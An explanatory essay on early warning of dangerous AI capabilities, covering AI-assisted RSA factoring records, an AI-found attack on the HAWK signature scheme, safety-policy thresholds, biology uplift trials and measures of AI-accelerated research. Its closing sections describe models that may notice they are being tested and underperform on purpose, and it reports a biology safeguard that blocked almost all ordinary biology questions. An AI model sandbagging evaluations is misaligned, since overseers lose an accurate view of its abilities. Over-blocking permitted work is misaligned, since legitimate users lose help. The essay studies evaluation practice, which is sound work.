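Progress in code-breaking is easier to verify than progress in hacking, because anyone can check the results with a calculator. RSA encryption relies on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Whoever finds the primes can read the messages, and researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers. From February 2020 the record was 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number and announced it in a short note, *RSA-896* (2026).

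All these records used the number field sieve, the best known method for numbers of this size. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The third column of the table applies this formula, taking the 829-bit number as 1.

| Date | Bits | Relative work | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 768 | 0.16 | |
| December 2019 | 795 | 0.37 | |
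| February 2020 | 829 | 1 | 2,700 processor-core years |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 | 2.6 | 13 graphics-processor years |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 | 6.7 | 30 graphics-processor years |

The 2020 figure comes from Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), and the last one from Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*.

Two records in 16 days, after more than six years without one, look less like a breakthrough in light of the longer history. Between 2009 and 2020 the record grew by about six bits a year, and at that pace it would have reached 868 bits by September 2026. Lu's result therefore came about a year late, while Weis's came four to five years early. The work needed to set the record grew 6.7-fold in six and a half years, doubling every 2.4 years, which is about as fast as computing usually gets cheaper.

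The method was not new either. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu used CADO-NFS, the same free program as the 2020 team, and moved its heaviest calculations to graphics processors. Lu estimated the cost at about $414,000 and said that sieving, the longest step, had become about ten times cheaper than with the best published techniques. Sieving took 78% of the computing, so the older techniques would have cost about $3.3 million. Several governments and large companies could have paid that at any time since 2020.

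The record had stalled mainly because hardly anyone was trying to break it. One team set both the 2019 and 2020 records. One of its members, Nadia Heninger, told SciTechDaily that regular records are needed to keep advice on key sizes up to date, but no larger result followed for six years. The speech recognition record had similarly stalled after 2004, when NIST stopped running its test.

AI mattered because it reduced the skilled labour an attempt required. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, but the later technical account credits Cognition's Devin agents with helping to write and tune the graphics-processor code and organise the calculation. Weis used Claude to adapt existing software. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis ran it on idle graphics processors. With less skilled labour needed for programming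 and spare machines available, one person could do what had previously taken a team.

Small early results would have given little warning. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* factored a 512-bit number entirely on graphics processors in July 2026, two months before Lu's record. But others first factored that number in 1999, and the Paderborn program uses an older method that is slower than the number field sieve on larger numbers. A cost estimate would have been more useful. The formula, the free software and the 2020 computing costs were public, so a forecaster could have calculated what the next record would cost and watched for when one enthusiast with access to spare hardware could afford it.

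By the same formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times Weis's figure, or roughly 900 graphics-processor years, and probably more in practice. Some old systems still use such keys. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make these keys easier to attack, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). For the 2,048-bit keys in common use, *Is RSA broken?* puts the work at about 35 billion times that of the 896-bit record, a gap that would take a new idea, rather than better engineering, to close.

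### HAWK and the shortage of expert attention

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to verify who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a US government competition run by NIST and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes how Mythos Preview, with one researcher, found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was no expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped manage the project.

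The attack roughly halves the effective key length. For a small version of HAWK, it cuts the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and the designers could have restored security by doubling the key size. But that would have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction, and they withdrew it the day after the announcement.

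Part of the idea that ended this stall already existed. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they left open whether anyone could. Experts had looked for weaknesses, but none had used the symmetry that Mythos Preview found. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind modern encryption for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

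Anthropic's second result supports him. For about the same $100,000, Mythos Preview attacked a weakened version of AES, probably the most studied cipher in the world, with 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It made the best attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster. This is a real advance on the previous best result, from 2013, but the attack is still far too slow to carry out, and the improvement is much smaller than the factor of 67 million for HAWK. The same model and budget achieved much more where fewer people had looked. Two targets are too few to prove the point, especially since a new scheme is more likely to have an undiscovered weakness than one that has survived for 25 years.

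So HAWK probably remained unbroken because it lacked sustained expert attention, although breaking it did take an idea. The record on weakened AES is a better example of progress stalling for lack of ideas, though low expectations may also have played a part. Claude's first runs ended with reports that the cipher was too well studied for an improvement to be likely. It made progress only after a researcher insisted several times on something new. Nobody had much reason to press a human expert who gave the same answer.

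No specialised score pointed to either result in advance. Anthropic writes that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, and the code-breaking benchmark it helped to publish came out only alongside the attacks. A forecaster would have had to rely on more general signs. Mythos Preview had shown in April that it could find flaws in software, and OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, one or two months after these signs.

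The attack by itself was also a weaker sign of new ability than it seemed. People had already broken several candidates in an earlier NIST competition, including SIKE, which took about an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK differed in its cost and in its operator's lack of specialist knowledge. Many other encryption methods have received less scrutiny than HAWK did. When an attempt costs $100,000 and needs no specialist, years without a successful attack are poor evidence that those methods are safe.

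## Early-warning tests for biological weapons and automated AI research

Although anyone can verify an RSA record, nobody can safely check whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Companies instead test their models on harmless tasks and hope to get a warning in time. They also watch for automated AI research, in which models take over building better models, because it could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability.

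### Thresholds, alarms and safety margins

A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra safeguards. Companies run cheaper tests meant to alert them while a model is still below the threshold, and the gap between the capability level that triggers the alert and the threshold is the safety margin. In the ideal process Shah and colleagues describe, a company maps each threshold to a measurable test score, forecasts when a model will reach that score, and times its safeguards accordingly.

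Companies define most thresholds in words. The table gives the main ones from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version).

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them | Models that give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
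| New weapons | Models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop them | No separate level |
| AI research | Models that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or "double the rate of progress" in AI | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", or models that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at a similar cost |

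Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The second concerns weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model can reach a dangerous capability level between two rounds of testing. When a model reaches a threshold, the company may add safeguards, or move the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous. Moving it is reasonable when a test has proved too sensitive, but it also gives a company in a hurry an easy way to dismiss a warning. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier of levels for significant but less extreme harm.

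Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, the tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic dropped this numerical margin in 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. That is probably true, but without a number, outsiders can't check whether the margin is large enough.

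Other companies are no more precise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores cover written policies, which may differ from what companies do, and both policies in the table are newer than the ones scored.

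Early-warning tests are also useful only if developers act on the results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy turned some of the company's earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises certain protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do.

### How much time a margin gives

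If an ability grows at a steady rate, the warning time is

lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. A fourfold gap is two doublings, which gives eight months of warning if the ability doubles every four months and four months if it doubles every two months.

| Gap to the threshold | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
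|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 times | 21 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 16 times | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |

A fixed margin therefore gives a company less time as progress speeds up, which is when the company needs it most. Automated AI research could cause such a speed-up, which would shorten the warning for biology and every other area.

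Anthropic's old rule shows how the interval between tests reduces the warning a margin provides. The company's current policy gives ninefold growth in effective compute per year as an example of normal progress. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. The old rule required a new test after every fourfold increase and every three months. A model that narrowly missed triggering the alarm could therefore improve for three months before the next test, leaving almost seven months of warning. If progress were twice as fast, about two months would remain.

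Testing takes up some of the warning time too. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse. A three-month study would take up most of a four-month warning. They suggest fitting a formula that predicts a new model's danger from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, and saving human studies for spot checks and worrying predictions. This would be much faster, but a formula fitted to older models could easily miss a new kind of ability.

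The lead-time formula also fails if an ability improves suddenly. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was more than a year ahead of the trend, enough to use up a fourfold margin at once.

### False alarms and silent alarms

Suppose a dangerous ability has a 10% chance of arriving in any one year, and a test detects 80% of arrivals but gives a false alarm in 20% of the other years. In 1,000 such years, the ability arrives 100 times and the test detects 80 of them. In the other 900 years, it gives 180 false alarms. So 80 of the 260 alarms, or about 31%, are correct.

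Ignoring an alarm for that reason would be a mistake. For every 80 correct alarms there are 180 false ones, so acting on them is worthwhile if missing a real danger is more than 2.25 times as bad as taking a needless precaution. For a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, the ratio is surely far higher. Precautions may be worthwhile even without an alarm. The ability arrives in 20 of the 740 years without one, or 2.7%, so acting in those years is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than 36 times as bad as taking a needless precaution. Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter.

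The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic put protections in place against both kinds of weapon for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, tied to the particular obstacles a model helps people overcome.

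Precautions can also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so ordinary biologists could hardly use it for their work.

A second test would make alarms more reliable if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it had the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first, an alarm from both tests would be right 64% of the time. Adding a second biology quiz to a first would help much less, because a model that answers biology questions well but can't help in a laboratory would set off both.

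### Knowledge tests and laboratory trials

Models do very well on tests of biological knowledge. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked questions about practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Taken alone, this result might suggest that a novice with a chatbot now has better advice than most experts could give.

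Hong and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the help of AI models or with only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

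With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Vaccaro and colleagues measure a model's contribution as an uplift ratio, people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. The ratio in this trial was 0.8, but by a standard calculation the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to almost 3. A fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, is therefore very unlikely, but AI could still have doubled the novices' chances. Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks and estimated an uplift of 1.4 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

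Laboratory work requires manual skill and the judgement to notice that something has gone wrong, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results. The knowledge test gave either a false alarm or an early one about novices making weapons, and we can't tell which from a test that nearly every new model passes. The trial measured something much closer to the real danger, but it used models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared.

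### The decision on Mythos 5.2

The novice trial helps little in judging CB-2, which concerns what well-funded teams could do with a model in place of a rare specialist. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had scientists work with the model on two stand-in problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

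If 16 hours count as two working days, the model made the work more than seven times faster. That exceeds the fivefold uplift mentioned above, but it relies on the graders' estimate because they did not time a second group working without the model. Even with that speedup, a team still needs its specialist if the plan it writes is unworkable.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, a judgement it had already found difficult for earlier models. In June it called the answer for Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for any previous model, according to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026). In September it held the same judgement "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

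The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision because the improvement was modest and probably not enough to cross the threshold. But he asked what result would have crossed it and doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

His doubt is justified, because the lead-time formula needs a threshold on the same scale as the test, and no number of working days saved corresponds to CB-2. The estimated saving nearly doubled from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, but nobody can say whether reaching CB-2 would take one more doubling or five. The model's main weakness was poor judgement, which a new training method might quickly fix. In hacking, Opus 4.6 had a similar weakness at exploiting flaws, but Mythos Preview, two months later, did not.

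Biology also has fewer quick tests than hacking. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the determination relied heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Also in May, Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 to match the threat more closely. This may well be an improvement, but it makes judgements from before and after the revision harder to compare. In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, the biosecurity group SecureBio argues that the warning signs in hacking were relatively clear because experts could define the danger better than they can in biology.

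### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

A company can measure AI's effect on AI research directly, in its own work. Google DeepMind expects attackers to put more effort into misusing a model than its own testers do, but it does not expect anyone outside the company to work much harder at AI research than it does. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence, though it is hard to work out how fast progress would have been without AI.

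Anthropic's threshold requires as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In its example, growth in effective compute would rise from ninefold to about 81-fold a year. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady overall pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that progress may never accelerate if other factors keep offsetting the gains from AI. Under this rule, AI could take over a large share of the research without triggering the threshold.

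METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

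An estimate like this can't show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2. If we treat the 95% range as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is roughly 40%. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

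In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. METR (2026) also tested that model before its release and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

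Because the measurement is uncertain, an alarm meant to go off before progress doubles would have to be set well below 2, perhaps at 1.5. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier thresholds may be sensible but doesn't set any.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. However, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two companies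 may really differ, but they also use different indexes and baselines.

In a more specific test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and draw conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

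If that trend was smooth, models matched the best experts around May or June 2026. In December 2025 they would have been less than a third as efficient, and someone who knew the doubling time could have predicted about five months ahead when they would catch up. But the study appeared only in October, too late to warn anyone. Its result also doesn't mean a whole laboratory works 2.3 times as fast, since the tasks covered only one part of research and the model competed against individuals instead of teams.

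### Proposed lists of warning signs

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to find warning signs in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Experts list the milestones that might lead to a dangerous or transformative ability, then draw an arrow from each milestone to the ones it would make easier. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", because reaching it could lead to progress in several areas. One candidate canary for general AI was a flexible memory that lets a program store what it learns and reuse it elsewhere.

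This is a sensible way to look for precursors like the one in Howe's small networks, which reliably formed before the ability he studied. But Howe could test his precursor on dozens of networks, whereas a canary depends on expert opinion about a route nobody has taken yet. Feng-Hsiung Hsu's 2007 plan for a Go machine would have produced canaries such as faster chips and better search-tree pruning. AlphaGo took a different route, so someone watching for those canaries would have missed the deep networks of 2014.

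In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prefer signs that depend less on which route AI development takes. They suggest tracking the length of tasks that models can complete alone, scores on tests whose questions stay private, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They consider AI's effect on AI research to be the most relevant sign of sudden gains. Because each measure is unreliable, they recommend following several at once and updating them more than once a year.

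They also propose events that should make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as a model completing software projects of several weeks by itself. The lead-time formula gives a rough date for this. The earlier estimate of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, from September 2026, was 20 to 40 hours. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is one or two doublings away, so at four months per doubling, models would get there between January and May 2027. Those dates are for a 50% success rate, and reliable work would come later.

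Another of their triggers, AI automating more than half of AI research, sounds just as concrete but is much harder to apply. Google DeepMind's figures would put automation above half if we measure the share of code that AI writes, but far below half if we measure the share of changes that need no human help.

### What differs from speech recognition and Go

Researchers tested speech recognition on recordings of real telephone calls and Go programs in real games, so the tests were close to the abilities themselves. For biological weapons, they have to use a proxy, a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks, and suggest that they should explain at least a quarter of the variation. A proxy that just met this minimum would leave three quarters unexplained, and nobody can check whether results on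 safe tasks predict the ability to make a real weapon.

The key evidence about Go was also public by December 2014. Today's strongest models may spend months inside a company before release, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic publishes a full risk report only every three to six months. It promises an extra analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing harmful aims of its own, but outsiders depend on the company to reach that conclusion. METR's view of Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September but was published on 9 November, a delay of about seven weeks, which is most of a doubling for an ability that doubles every two months.

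Testers may also fail to find everything a model can do. People had strong reasons to make AlphaGo play as well as possible, but a company's testers have limited time, and an attacker may later find better instructions or connect the model to better tools. If this doubles what the model can do, the warning time shrinks by one doubling time. With a fourfold gap and a four-month doubling time, it would fall from eight months to four.

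A language model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which Go programs could not do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limitations of its analysis the possibilities that hidden abilities are stronger than the company believes, that models notice they are being tested more often than it believes, and that abilities change suddenly with scale. If the alarm had a fourfold margin, a model that showed only a quarter of its ability would not set it off until it reached the threshold.

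Proxy tasks can overstate or understate danger, and the knowledge tests probably made novices look more dangerous than they were. Weak testing and deliberate underperformance always make a model look safer than it is. Companies can't learn the size of these errors from experience, as speech researchers could when real users tried each new system. The 80% and 20% in the false-alarm calculation are assumptions, and finding the true rates would require a record of which dangerous abilities arrived and which did not.
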